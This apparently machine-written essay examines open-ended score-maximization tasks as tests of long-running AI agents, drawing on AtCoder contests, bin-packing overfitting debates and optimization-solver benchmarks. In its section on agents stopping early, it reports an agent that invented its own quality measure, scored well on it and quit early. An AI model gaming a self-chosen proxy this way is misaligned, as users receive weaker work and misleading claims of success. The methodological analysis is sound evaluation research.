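# Open-Ended Score-Maximization Tasks as Tests of Long-Horizon Autonomous Agents

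## What a score-maximization task is, and why it is proposed as a test of long-running agents

A score-maximization task is scored by a number that can keep improving, with no known or reachable best value. Programming contests have included such tasks for years, and researchers in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, have long used them to compare methods. Since about 2024, researchers have also given them to AI agents, which are language-model systems that write and run code, look at the results and choose their next steps. An agent that works this way unattended for hours or days is called a long-horizon agent. Pass/fail benchmarks, in which an agent either solves each task or does not, are more common, but several research groups now argue that score-maximization tasks better measure long unattended work.

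### A delivery problem

The Japanese contest company AtCoder (2021) gave contestants four hours on 14 November to work on a problem called Food Delivery, usually known by its contest code, ahc006. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made from AtCoder's contests, reprints the full statement. Each input, called an instance, lists 1,000 orders, each with a restaurant and a customer at random points on a square map 800 units wide. A program must choose 50 orders and print a route that starts and ends at the office in the middle and reaches each chosen restaurant before its customer. The courier can carry any number of meals at once. The program earns 10⁸/(1000 + L) points, rounded, where L is the length of the route, measured as if all streets ran north–south or east–west. It has two seconds for each instance, and its score is the total over 100 instances.

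There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 orders from 1,000, and for any one choice about 10¹⁴³ permitted sequences of stops. Contestants therefore write heuristics, methods that find good answers without a guarantee that they are the best. Under wata's announcement on the programming site Codeforces, one contestant described a simple heuristic that discards orders far from the centre, then keeps going to the nearest restaurant or the nearest customer whose meal is already on board. It earned 1,459,751 points and ranked 189th of 522. The same contestant mentioned rivals above 2 million. A heuristic with the first score has a typical route of about 5,850 units, while a score of 2 million corresponds to about 4,000. The scoring rule does not set a score at which the task is finished.

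The usual next step is local search, which starts with a complete route, exchanges two stops, and keeps the change if the route gets shorter. This tends to get stuck at a local optimum, a route that no single small change improves although a quite different route is shorter. Queen Mary University of London's *Heuristic Algorithms* has an example with only five stops. Simulated annealing can escape a local optimum because it sometimes accepts a worse route. It accepts a change that lengthens the route by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the program runs. In *AtCoder Heuristic First-step Vol.1*, a set of lecture slides that uses a delivery task of this kind, takumi152 (2025) lowers the temperature from 1,000 to 10. On that schedule, a change that adds 100 units has a 90% chance of acceptance at the start, 37% halfway through and about 1 in 22,000 at the end. A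 contestant still has to choose which changes to try, how to evaluate them quickly and how fast to lower the temperature. Each choice can be tested and revised, and the contestant who wrote the nearest-stop heuristic ran out of time before trying the next idea.

Routing problems of this family are NP-hard, which means that every known method for solving all instances exactly can take impractically long on large ones. But this describes only the worst case. Researchers at the University of Waterloo found the provably shortest tour of a 128-stop delivery instance in seven minutes on an ordinary workstation, and averaged 142 seconds per instance on 1,107 instances from Amazon. A route in ahc006 has 100 stops, though the program must also choose which ones. The two-second limit is therefore at least part of the reason the best answer is out of reach there.

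Contestants in ahc006 were scored on a hidden test set of 100 instances. They saw their score on this set after every submission, and their highest score counted, with no further test. AtCoder's longer contests are stricter. Under the rules for AtCoder Heuristic Contest 003, the ranking during the contest uses a provisional score. After the contest, AtCoder runs each contestant's last submission on a larger set of new inputs.

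A total of 1.46 million points means nothing beside a result from some other task, so benchmarks with many tasks rescale. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLab*, a benchmark of 36 research and engineering tasks, fix two points for each task: a baseline, which is a correct but weak starting solution, and a reference, which is a strong human one. A result's position relative to these two is its anchored score. If 5,850 units were the baseline for ahc006 and 4,000 the reference, a route of 4,500 would have covered 1,350 of the 1,850 units between them and would score 0.73 on a linear scale. For tasks about speed Xu and colleagues use logarithms instead:

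s = ½ · log(b/m) / log(b/r)

Here b, r and m are the running times of the baseline, the reference and the agent's program. If the baseline takes 800 milliseconds and the reference takes 100, each halving of the running time adds one sixth to the score, and a program as fast as the reference scores 0.5.

The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and repeated turns. A score reflects both the model and the harness, and the harness can matter as much as the model. When Xu and colleagues moved one model to a different harness, with a prompt that urged it to keep optimizing, its mean score on 25 tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.64.

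### Four claims

The argument for testing agents in this way combines four claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

1. The scale has no ceiling.
2. A number carries more information than a pass.
3. A good score requires sustained iteration.
4. Hidden inputs prevent memorising and tuning to the test.

Imajuku and colleagues say that comparisons stay meaningful even after agents overtake the best people, because true optima are out of reach. Scores still have a ceiling, since each instance of ahc006 has finitely many sensible routes and one of them is shortest. But nobody knows where that ceiling is, and strong agents could cluster just beneath it without anyone being able to tell. Anchoring can also impose a ceiling. Xu and colleagues cap their scores at 1, which in the example above happens at 12.5 milliseconds, and any faster program gets the same score. On their linear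 scale the cap is the human reference, so an agent that beats the reference gets no more credit than one that matches it.

Raw scores carry more information than pass/fail grades. If three agents score 0.49, 0.51 and 0.95 on a task with a pass mark of 0.5, pass/fail grading gives the second and third the same result, even though the second is much closer to the first. The raw scores preserve the agents' order and the distances between them. But if the same agent's score varies by 0.05 between runs, the 0.02 gap between the first two is unreliable, and they may well swap places on a rerun.

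Pass/fail benchmarks can also recover the detail that a single pass mark loses. The simplest way is to use many tasks. With 500 independent tasks, the standard error of the share solved is at most 2.2 percentage points, whereas long scored tasks are expensive and come in small sets, with 36 in *AutoLab* and 40 in *ALE-Bench*. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) splits each task into separately checked subtasks, so an agent that completes most of a task receives partial credit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, arranges tasks by how long people need to complete them. A fair comparison has to measure scored tasks against these refined benchmarks as well as against those with a single pass mark.

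Some evidence suggests that agents lose points by stopping early. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes two models that each had twelve hours for a three-dimensional reconstruction task. One invented its own measure of quality, did well on it and stopped after 12.1 minutes. The other kept revising its method, and its final result scored 27% higher on the hidden evaluation. This is a single case, and the developers of the winning model chose it. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has much broader data, covering 665 runs on AutoLab and 724 fully recorded runs on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of software tasks with a 20-hour limit. On AutoLab, 66% of the runs ended because the agent decided to stop. The paper compares runs that ended early with runs of the same model on the same task that had scores within five points at that moment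 but continued. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. This comparison alone doesn't show whether the agents gained by building on their earlier work or by making more independent attempts.

Hidden inputs are meant to prevent two kinds of cheating. If the 100 instances of ahc006 were public, a contestant could spend a week computing good routes for them and submit a program that only prints those routes. It would score very well but be useless on any other list of orders. The other kind is overfitting, which means tuning a method to the test inputs until its score overstates how well it does on new ones. Hidden inputs rule out stored routes but only limit overfitting, because a contestant who sees a score after each submission can keep whichever version happens to suit those 100 instances. A model's training data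 may also include good solutions, since the statement of ahc006 has been public since 2021 and contestants can read one another's programs after the contest.

### The best of many tries

The most serious problem is with the claim about iteration. Suppose an agent learns nothing from one attempt to the next, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that N independent attempts all score below x is x^N, so the expected best score is N/(N + 1). That is 0.5 for one attempt, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine. Keeping only the best of N independent attempts, known as best-of-N, can therefore make a mediocre agent look excellent after nine attempts.

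The history of the run also doesn't show that the agent isn't learning. Its best-so-far curve, which plots the highest score reached by each moment, climbs steeply at first and then levels off, much as it would if the agent were learning. The kth attempt sets a new record with probability 1/k, so nine attempts yield 2.8 records on average, counting the first. An observer with only the curve would see an agent that improved its work about twice and finished at 0.9. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that run for twelve hours or more, makes the same point about its own rising curves. Real agents do make many attempts; one that Imajuku and colleagues tested wrote about 1,000 programs.

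Blind sampling can compete with more elaborate methods in practice. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared it with ShinkaEvolve, a system that has a language model improve on earlier programs, on nine open-ended mathematical problems with a budget of $20 per problem. Keeping the best of a set of independent samples matched ShinkaEvolve on two problems and beat it on two. A variant that showed the model some of its earlier working programs, picked at random, did as well or better on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so the exact counts are weak evidence. Still, several of these problems allowed a high score without any cumulative work.

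The uniform distribution is a simplifying assumption. If every fresh attempt landed between 0.3 and 0.5, the best of nine would average 0.48 and no number of retries would pass 0.5. On such a task, a score of 0.8 would be good evidence of something besides luck. How much a score reveals about iteration therefore depends on how high fresh attempts can score, which varies by task and has to be measured. In replays by Zheng and colleagues, starting a new run from scratch whenever an agent quit, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE, even though each restart discarded the agent's earlier work. But taking time from a run that was still working and giving it to a fresh one lowered scores by 5.8 and 5.1 points, respectively.

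In sustained work, as opposed to a run that is merely long, later steps use what earlier steps found. For example, an agent on ahc006 might discover that distant orders are not worth considering, keep that rule while it replaces the nearest-stop method with annealing, then notice that the program spends most of its two seconds recomputing distances and fix that. The fix would have made no sense before the switch to annealing. Another agent might spend the same time writing fifty unrelated programs and submit the best-scoring one, perhaps for the same score. Elapsed time and step counts do not distinguish these two agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, and it calls a task long-horizon only when the outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors over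 repeated interactions.

One way to test for sustained work, used in *EdgeBench*, is to compare an agent's best result from one unbroken run with its best result from several shorter runs of the same total length, with its files and notes wiped between them. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the run itself, applying rule-based measures to how agents frame a problem, carry out a plan and respond to feedback. In that study of seven models on 36 long tasks, the strongest solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques. An agent that already knows one such technique, annealing, can write it into its first program for ahc006, before it has received any feedback.

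## The bin-packing dispute and Hooker's critique: overfitting to benchmark instances

In the 1990s, operations researchers argued about whether a good score on well-known test inputs is evidence of a good method. Much of the argument ran in the *Journal of Heuristics*, and its main example was bin packing, the problem of fitting a list of items into as few identical bins as possible. Bin packing is NP-hard, like the delivery problem. Anyone can check a proposed packing by adding up the item sizes in each bin, but proving that no better packing exists can be very difficult.

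Levine and Ducatelle's *Ant Colony Optimisation and Local Search for Bin Packing and Cutting Stock* gives an example with 14 items and bins of capacity 10. The items start in six bins: 3+3+3, 6+2+1, 5+2, 4+3, 7+2 and 5+4. The procedure empties the two least-filled bins, swaps the freed items for smaller ones in the other bins, and ends with five full bins. The sizes add up to 50, so five is the minimum. Dividing the total size by the capacity and rounding up always gives a lower bound on the number of bins, and a packing that meets it is optimal. If the best known packing uses one bin more than the bound, either the search missed a better packing or no packing can meet the bound, and the bin count alone doesn't show which.

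The swaps are not necessary here, because first-fit decreasing also packs this list into five bins. This standard heuristic takes the items from largest to smallest and puts each into the first bin with room. The example explains the exchange procedure but doesn't show that the procedure is needed. Ian Gent, a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde, made a similar complaint about a set of published test instances.

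### Five open instances

To compare methods, researchers need to run them on the same inputs. J. E. Beasley's OR-Library, named for operations research, has supplied shared instances since 1990, at first by email. Some of these instances are much older. One file, which Beasley describes in *Multidimensional knapsack problem*, holds seven problems from a 1967 paper on choosing research projects.

Emanuel Falkenauer introduced 160 bin-packing instances along with a genetic algorithm, a method that keeps a population of solutions and combines parts of them. In 80 instances, the bins have capacity 150 and the item sizes are spread uniformly between 20 and 100, with 20 instances each of 120, 250, 500 and 1,000 items. The other 80 consist of triplets, groups of three items that must share a bin in an optimal packing. Falkenauer's algorithm copies whole bins from one packing into another, removes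 the bins that contain duplicates, and reinserts the displaced items with swaps like those above.

A huge number of packings use exactly one bin too many, so the algorithm can't use the bin count to choose among them. During the search, it instead scores each packing by squaring the filled fraction of each bin and taking the average. The six-bin packing above scores 0.70. Another six-bin packing of the same items, with four full bins, one holding 9 and one holding 1, scores 0.80 and is closer to a five-bin packing. This is a good argument for using graded scores to guide a search, but it doesn't apply to what an examiner should report at the end.

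Falkenauer's genetic algorithm did very well on the uniform instances. In the results that Levine and Ducatelle reproduce, it used a total of five bins more than the lower bounds, two on the 120-item instances and three on the 250-item ones. An established procedure by Martello and Toth, given broadly similar running times, used 136 more than the bounds. The larger instances were easier for the genetic algorithm, which reached the bound on all of them, probably because a long list offers many more combinations that fill a bin exactly.

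That left five open instances, on which the reported packings were only conjectured to be optimal. Gent (1998) settled all five in *Heuristic Solution of Open Bin Packing Problems*, finding better packings for four and proving the reported packing optimal for the fifth. Gent found these solutions by hand or with very simple heuristics. Some of the programs that grew out of this work found better packings than Falkenauer's genetic algorithm, which averaged 1,337 seconds on the 250-item instances, and ran up to 10,000 times faster. Gent concluded that benchmark problems should be hard and that these apparently weren't.

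The four packings are correct, as anyone can check by adding up the sizes. They show that a sophisticated algorithm's failure on an instance is poor evidence that the instance is difficult. The algorithm had still beaten Martello and Toth's procedure by a wide margin over the whole set, so the packings don't show that it was bad. Gent also had an advantage that a general solver lacks, because other people's work had already reduced the problem to five particular lists of numbers.

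Later results favour Gent on the uniform instances. *BPPLIB* (Delorme, Iori and Martello, 2018), a library of bin-packing programs and instances, classes Falkenauer's uniform set as easy. A simple heuristic met a lower bound on six of the 80 instances. An exact solver called VPSOLVER found provably optimal packings for the other 74 in about 0.1 seconds each, and for all 80 triplet instances in 0.4 seconds each. But difficulty depended on the solver. BELOV, another exact program, finished only 57 of the triplet instances within a minute, yet it solved all 17 instances selected by Wäscher and Gau, while VPSOLVER solved six. If a researcher tested only one of these last two sets, the choice of set would determine which program looked better.

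The dispute also suggests that such a task may be less open-ended than it looks. A list of 120 items with an average size of 60 needs about 48 bins of capacity 150. If every serious method uses either 48 or 49, the bin count is in effect a pass/fail grade.

### Whether a general method can be overfitted

In *On method overfitting*, Falkenauer (1998) accepted that benchmarks should be hard but thought it more important that a method be useful for more than beating one benchmark. Falkenauer argued that concentrating on a particular set of instances easily leads to publications that are of little help with practical problems. This is a fair objection to a method built around five known lists, but it is not a defence of the instances and does not affect the validity of Gent's packings.

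Gent (1999) answered in *A Response to “On method overfitting”* that "if special-purpose methods can be overfitted to benchmarks, so can general methods." The designer of a genetic algorithm can adjust its population size, mutation rate and scoring formula while watching the results on a fixed set of instances. The settings may then suit those instances unusually well, even though the code never mentions any of them. Finding out whether this had happened to Falkenauer's algorithm would require testing it on new instances.

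Levine and Ducatelle provide a clear example of the practice Gent had in mind. Their method, modelled on ants that leave scent trails, has a setting β that controls how strongly it prefers large items. They ran the pure version of the method on all of Falkenauer's uniform instances with β at 2, 5 and 10, and reported only the best of the three. The choice made a big difference on the larger instances. They disclosed how they chose β, but a user with a new list of items would not know in advance which value to pick, so the published figures are somewhat too favourable.

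FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model write small programs and keeps revising the ones that score well. It produced heuristics for online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the program must place each one before seeing the next. It developed two of these heuristics on training instances generated the same way as Falkenauer's 120-item set. The better of the two beat the best hand-designed rules on new instances with item sizes drawn from the same distribution.

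Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared five heuristics written by language models, three of them from FunSearch, with five traditional rules on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. They measured the average percentage of bins each used above the lower bound on the number needed. Best Fit, a traditional rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it, ranked first overall and was best or tied for best on all but two datasets. Two of the FunSearch heuristics were trained on uniformly distributed item sizes. The stronger one ranked second overall, so it performed well despite its narrow training distribution. The other won outright on one dataset but ranked eighth of ten overall. The third FunSearch heuristic, trained on item sizes from a Weibull distribution (a skewed bell curve common in scheduling data), came last on every dataset, including one that used a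 Weibull distribution with different settings.

FunSearch's original tests used unseen instances, but so similar to the training instances that the tests could detect memorised answers but not dependence on the distribution. The hidden instances of the delivery task ahc006 have the same limitation, because they come from the same random process as the examples contestants can generate themselves. This is proper for a contest, and a high score is evidence of skill on that distribution of orders. Finding out whether the program could cope with restaurants clustered in a few streets, for example, would require testing it on a different distribution.

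Some newer work tests more broadly. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) still includes both of Falkenauer's families, but adds 28 instances chosen for difficulty and new ones with Weibull-distributed item sizes. It also varies the order in which items arrive.

### Hooker's case against races

The philosopher and operations researcher John Hooker made a more general critique before Gent and Falkenauer began their exchange. *Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) compared most experiments on algorithms to track meets. A researcher turns an idea into a program and runs it against known programs on standard problems. The researcher publishes if the new program wins, and otherwise the work counts as a failure. Hooker called this competitive testing and thought it suited product development but not research.

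One objection is that the race is hard to make fair. Everyone can use the same machine, but programming skill, effort and tuning are harder to equalise. Asking everyone to use neutral default settings does not help, because whoever writes a new program has to choose its defaults and has no reason to choose ones that do badly on the accepted benchmark. Established programs may also have benefited from decades of work. Hooker cites Lustig, Marsten and Shanno on interior-point methods, then a fairly new way of solving linear optimization problems. They suggested that researchers might have judged these methods too unpromising to pursue if the methods had arrived a couple of years later, after the older simplex programs had improved.

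Even a fair competition would not show why one program was faster than another, because competitors use every technique they can think of and their programs end up differing in many ways at once. Commercial programs may also contain features that the vendor keeps secret. Hooker observed that researchers do learn why things work while they are designing a program, but usually through quick, informal trials that they never publish.

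The part of Hooker's critique closest to the bin-packing dispute is his account of how instances and methods select each other, which can happen without anyone behaving dishonestly. New test problems usually appear in a paper that introduces a new algorithm, and the paper would probably not have appeared if the algorithm had done badly on them. Problems that existing methods handle well are therefore more likely to become standard. Once they are standard, a new method with different strengths looks weak on them, and its inventor may give up or fail to publish.

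Selection can also bias a benchmark against the methods used to filter it. *Bin Packing Problem Instances* generated a large collection and discarded every instance that any of four heuristics or a version of Falkenauer's algorithm solved to optimality, which left 15,830 "hard" ones. Suppose two methods each solve 90% of all instances and fail independently. If a researcher keeps only the instances on which the first method fails, the first scores zero and the second scores 90%, although they are equally good. A benchmark that excludes whatever current AI models can solve would be just as unfair to those models in a comparison with new ones.

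Hooker also objected to the work of polishing code. To win a race, a researcher has to write in a low-level language, measure where the program spends its time, and remove the inefficiencies one by one. Hooker thought this wasted the field's natural advantage, that one person with a workstation can run a great many experiments without a laboratory or a grant. The judgement may be different for an AI agent, because this polishing is long, tedious and full of feedback. A test of sustained work might reasonably include it, though the score would still reflect a mixture of good ideas and patience.

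### Varying one feature at a time

Hooker proposed controlled experiments instead of races between algorithms, and took the main example from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every formula in a list is true. A common algorithm sets a variable to true, simplifies the formulas, and goes back to try false if it finds no solution. Its speed seems to depend on the branching rule, which determines which variable to try next. Hooker and V. Vinay compared programs that differed only in this rule.

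They had two explanations for why some rules work better. A good rule might choose the branch most likely to contain a solution, or the branch that simplifies the remaining formulas the most. They modeled both explanations mathematically and derived predictions about which rules should do well. The experiments clearly refuted the first explanation's predictions and were consistent with the second's. Because the programs were deliberately plain, they ran more slowly than the best published ones, so by the usual standards the study had contributed nothing. Hooker also advised measuring what the theory predicts, in this case the number of branches explored, and leaving running time for later.

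Hooker recommended a factorial design for learning how instances affect a method. The researcher lists the features that might matter, chooses several values for each, and generates a batch of instances for every combination. Delorme and colleagues have a collection of this form, with eight numbers of items, twelve capacities, two minimum item sizes and two maximum sizes. It contains ten instances for each of the 384 combinations, so each number of items has 480 instances with the same mix of the other features.

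One of the programs Delorme and colleagues ran on it, ARCFLOW, treats a filled bin as a path from 0 to the capacity, where an item of size 30 is a step of length 30. It passes the resulting equations to a general-purpose solver. They tried two solvers, the commercial Cplex and the free SCIP, without changing the rest of the program. They had first set aside the instances that a simple heuristic solved by matching a lower bound. Counting those as solved restores the balance of the design and gives the following totals for a limit of one minute per instance.

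| Items per instance | Solved with Cplex, of 480 | Solved with SCIP, of 480 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 480 | 480 |
| 100 | 480 | 471 |
| 200 | 480 | 399 |
| 300 | 478 | 349 |
| 400 | 476 | 331 |
| 500 | 468 | 324 |
| 750 | 462 | 326 |
| 1,000 | 455 | 320 |

A race would show only that Cplex is better, but the table also shows how performance changes with the number of items. With SCIP, the program solves 131 fewer instances when the lists grow from 50 to 300 items, but only 29 fewer when they grow from 300 to 1,000. The number of items therefore cannot fully explain the difficulty. A plausible explanation is that the equations depend mainly on the capacity and the number of different item sizes. Capacities in this collection stop at 1,000, so a long list soon contains most of the permitted sizes, and further items are mostly repeats that hardly enlarge the problem.

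If this is right, raising the capacity while keeping the number of items at 1,000 should make SCIP fail more often, and restricting the list to a few dozen different sizes should make it succeed again. Another experiment could refute this prediction. Delorme and colleagues have some supporting evidence. SCIP solved 320 of 323 instances in an older set with an average of 1,735 variables in the equations, but 39 of 244 in a set with an average of 39,307. Cplex solved 202 of those 244. The two sets also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't replace a controlled test.

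A weakness of Hooker's approach is that the researcher has to guess which features matter. Random satisfiability problems tend to be hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is near a critical value. But Hooker pointed out that practical problems with the same ratio vary enormously in difficulty, because they contain structures that random generation almost never produces. An experimenter who tested only random problems could easily conclude that only the ratio matters.

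An agent leaderboard is a competitive test in Hooker's sense, because its entries can differ in model, harness, prompt and budget at once. The *AutoLab* comparison of two harnesses is better because it kept the model fixed, but it changed the prompt along with the harness, so the result cannot separate their effects. The *EdgeBench* comparison of unbroken and restarted runs is closer to what Hooker wanted, because only the agent's access to its earlier work varies.

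### Hidden instances and the choice of a test set

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem (1997) limits what any choice of instances can show. If every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidate solutions gets equal weight, any two search methods that never examine the same candidate twice do equally well on average. For instance, if three candidates each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments, and a method that examines two candidates finds a 1 in six of them, whichever two it chooses. The theorem does not imply that all bin-packing heuristics are equally good. In most of those assignments, similar candidates have unrelated scores, whereas moving one item between bins changes a packing only slightly, and a bin-packing program can also read the item sizes before it tries anything. The theorem does imply that one method can be better than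 another only on some range of problems, so a claim of superiority has to specify that range, though the theorem does not help in choosing it.

Independent challenges partly answer Hooker's critique. If an organiser collects new instances, keeps them hidden and runs every program on the same machine, authors can't choose problems that favour their own method or tune to the final test. The International Timetabling Competition of 2007 worked roughly like this: its organisers published some instances at the start and others shortly before the deadline, and kept a third group hidden. Hooker credited the DIMACS challenges, an earlier series in which researchers submitted programs to be run on a common suite of problems, with encouraging more responsible testing. But he objected that the entries still differed in too many ways for anyone to infer why one had won. Hidden instances don't solve that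 problem, but they do make the ranking more trustworthy, which is enough for someone choosing a program for problems of the same kind.

Later guidance mostly kept both kinds of test. Richard Barr and colleagues published *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods* (1995) in the same volume as Hooker's paper. They accepted comparisons with established methods but wanted authors to report their parameter settings and how solution quality changes with running time. In their tutorial on evaluating heuristics (2001), Ronald Rardin and Reha Uzsoy compare the merits of real data, random variations on real data, published libraries and wholly artificial instances. Thomas Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues, in *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), advise researchers to state a study's goal first and then choose problems to suit it.

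In *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms* (2002), David Johnson agrees with Hooker that experiments should look for explanations, but not that rough code is good enough. He asks for reasonably efficient programs, partly because a slow program restricts the experimenter to small instances, where the algorithm may behave differently. He also objects to judging a randomized method by the best result of many runs. A researcher who reports the best of ten one-minute runs has used ten minutes of computing, and should compare that result with what a rival method finds in ten minutes.

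## Public benchmarks of optimization solvers: scoring rules, noise and vendor withdrawals

Races between solvers continued after Hooker's criticism. Vendors of mixed-integer programming solvers, general-purpose programs that firms use to plan production, routes and staff rosters, have competed on public instances since the 1990s. For much of that time a university mathematician, not the vendors, ran the tests and published the results. The arrangement still ended in a dispute over how to turn many run times into a claim about the solvers.

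Lodi and Tramontani (2013), in *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, write a mixed-integer program as minimising cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, where some of the variables in x must be whole numbers. Suppose a firm has to move 25 pallets as cheaply as possible. A large van carries 8 and costs 4, and a small van carries 5 and costs 3. A solver using branch and bound first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier problem called a linear program. The solution is 3.125 large vans at a cost of 12.5, so no real plan can cost less than that. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one with at most three large vans and one with at least four. Any plan with four or more costs at least 16. With at most three, the relaxed solution includes a fifth of a small van, so the solver splits again. After a few more splits it has a plan with two vans of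 each kind, costing 14, and a proof that no other branch contains a cheaper one. Real solvers also add constraints that cut off fractional solutions, and run heuristics to find good plans early.

Because a solver can prove that its solution is optimal, benchmarks usually score it by how long it takes. The best van plan has a fixed cost, but nobody knows how quickly a program could find that plan and prove it optimal. Improving speed is therefore a score-maximization task for the developers.

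### MIPLIB and Mittelmann's tables

The standard instances come from MIPLIB, a library that Robert Bixby, E. A. Boyd and R. R. Indovina started in 1992. *MIPLIB 2017* (Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues, 2019) describes how the organisers of the sixth edition reduced 5,721 submitted instances to a collection of 1,065 and picked 240 of those for benchmarking. According to MIPLIB, they made most of the selection by solving a mixed-integer program whose objective was to include as many different applications as possible without giving any one too much weight.

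This is a good answer to Hooker's complaint that new test problems tend to be introduced with the algorithm that does well on them. But the 240 benchmark instances had to be numerically stable and solvable by at least one program available at the time, so the set left out problems that only a future method could solve. The instances are also public, so developers can overfit to them.

The set is also ageing. MIPLIB calls an instance easy if an ordinary solver finishes it within an hour on a desktop computer, and an update in January 2026 moved 30 instances of the larger collection from hard to easy. The organisers called for new problems in *MIPLIB 2024 Submission Now Open*, expecting another edition on the usual seven-year schedule. But *Beyond the Black Box* (November 2026), a paper on solver tuning, still used the 240 instances from 2017.

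Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, began publishing solver comparisons in the late 1990s. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2025) counts 22 benchmarks and 46 programs. For MIPLIB, each solver gets two hours per instance, and Mittelmann posts the full logs with the table.

### Ninety-nine instances

Vendors used these tables in their advertising. In a press release about the November 2009 results, Gurobi announced that its solver was "from 1.3 to 7.4 times faster" than its competitors. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019) reports that Gurobi made another such claim nine years later, at the annual meeting of INFORMS, the main American society for operations research. Gurobi said that Mittelmann's tests on MIPLIB 2017 showed its solver to be 2.69 times as fast as IBM's CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as FICO's Xpress. Those figures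 came from 99 of the 240 instances. On all 240, Mittelmann's table showed Gurobi to be 1.35 times as fast as CPLEX and 1.90 times as fast as Xpress with 48 processor threads, and 1.48 and 2.01 times as fast with 12.

Gurobi was the fastest solver with or without the selection, but the selection had doubled or tripled its lead. The company apologised on the last day of the conference and published a retraction on 7 November 2018. It admitted that it had chosen the 99 instances itself, and that it had credited Mittelmann with an analysis when he had only produced the log files. It said it "thought that our subset selection was fair". Three of its developers then drafted a paper on good benchmarking practice that works through a flawed comparison as a warning.

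IBM and FICO nevertheless demanded that Mittelmann remove their results from every benchmark, and Mittelmann took Gurobi's out as well. Xpress had left once before. Its previous owner, Dash, asked to leave after Mittelmann published a comparison with CPLEX in 2007, and FICO asked to come back in 2010. FICO explained its later withdrawal in a December 2018 notice, saying that public benchmarks "provide limited value to our customers". It had another motive for this view, because Xpress had been the slowest of the three solvers in the last table.

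Selected Gurobi results returned to Mittelmann's benchmarks in late November 2019, according to his talk *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*. His later *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* dates Gurobi's withdrawal to August 2024 and that of MindOpt, Alibaba's solver, to 24 December 2024. Gurobi argued that many of the test sets were too small and that the administrators lacked the time and resources to check solutions properly and detect over-tuning, especially now that vendors can tune solvers with machine learning. Poor results don't explain Gurobi's withdrawal, since it led Mittelmann's 2023 table, solving 227 of the 240 MIPLIB instances. COPT, a Chinese commercial solver, came second, solving 212 and taking 1.54 times as long.

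Mittelmann had been looking for over-tuning. Two of the linear programming benchmarks share 65 instances, 49 of them public and 16 hidden. In one of these benchmarks OptVerse, a Huawei solver that Mittelmann calls "the AI code", took 1.45 times as long as COPT on the public instances and 1.76 times as long on all 65. Because the second figure includes the public instances, the ratio on the hidden ones alone is higher and works out at roughly 3.2. The same calculation for MOSEK, an older commercial solver, gives a similar rise, from 5.95 on the public instances to about 15 on the hidden ones. Both vendors may have tuned to the public problems, or the hidden problems may happen to suit COPT, and the ratios alone aren't enough to tell which.

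The benchmarks continue in 2026 without their best-known entrants, so first place now goes to the fastest of the solvers whose owners allow publication. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* reproduces the MIPLIB results of 30 November 2025, in which COPT solved 91% of the instances and the runner-up took 4.14 times as long.

Commercial licences often contain a "DeWitt clause", which forbids users from publishing comparisons. In March, GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) introduced a partial workaround. GAMS, which makes modelling software, ran COPT, CPLEX and Xpress on the 233 MIPLIB instances of a benchmark called MIPfeas, but published only three composites, which take the best, average and worst of the three results on each instance. The best composite selects a solver for each instance after the results are known, and GAMS warns that probably no single solver performed that well.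 Mittelmann hosts the benchmark's results, and GAMS (2026) was still updating it in November.

In *How to Benchmark Optimization Solutions the Right Way*, Gurobi broadens its refusal to participate to cover public benchmarks in general. Some still include results for its solver. For example, Open Energy Benchmark's *The State of Solvers for Energy Planning* (2026) compares Gurobi with four open-source solvers on 213 problems.

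### Three averages and a time limit

A benchmark with 240 run times per solver needs a rule for reducing each solver's times to a single number. Here are invented times, in seconds, for three solvers on three instances, with three kinds of average.

| | Solver P | Solver Q | Solver R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy instance | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Medium instance | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Hard instance | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
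| Arithmetic mean | 407 | 733 | 817 |
| Geometric mean | 159 | 34 | 62 |
| Shifted geometric mean | 175 | 152 | 110 |

Each solver wins once. P has the lowest arithmetic mean because it saves at least 1,000 seconds on the hard instance, more than the others could possibly save on the rest. The geometric mean multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root, so halving a time has the same effect on any instance. Q wins by this rule because it is 20 times as fast as R on the easy instance, although the saving is less than two seconds. The shifted geometric mean, which Mittelmann uses, adds a constant s to every time before multiplying and subtracts it at the end:

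(∏ (tᵢ + s))^(1/n) − s

With the usual shift of 10 seconds, the times of Q and R on the easy instance become 10.1 and 12 seconds. Q's advantage there almost disappears, and R wins because it is four times as fast as the others on the medium instance.

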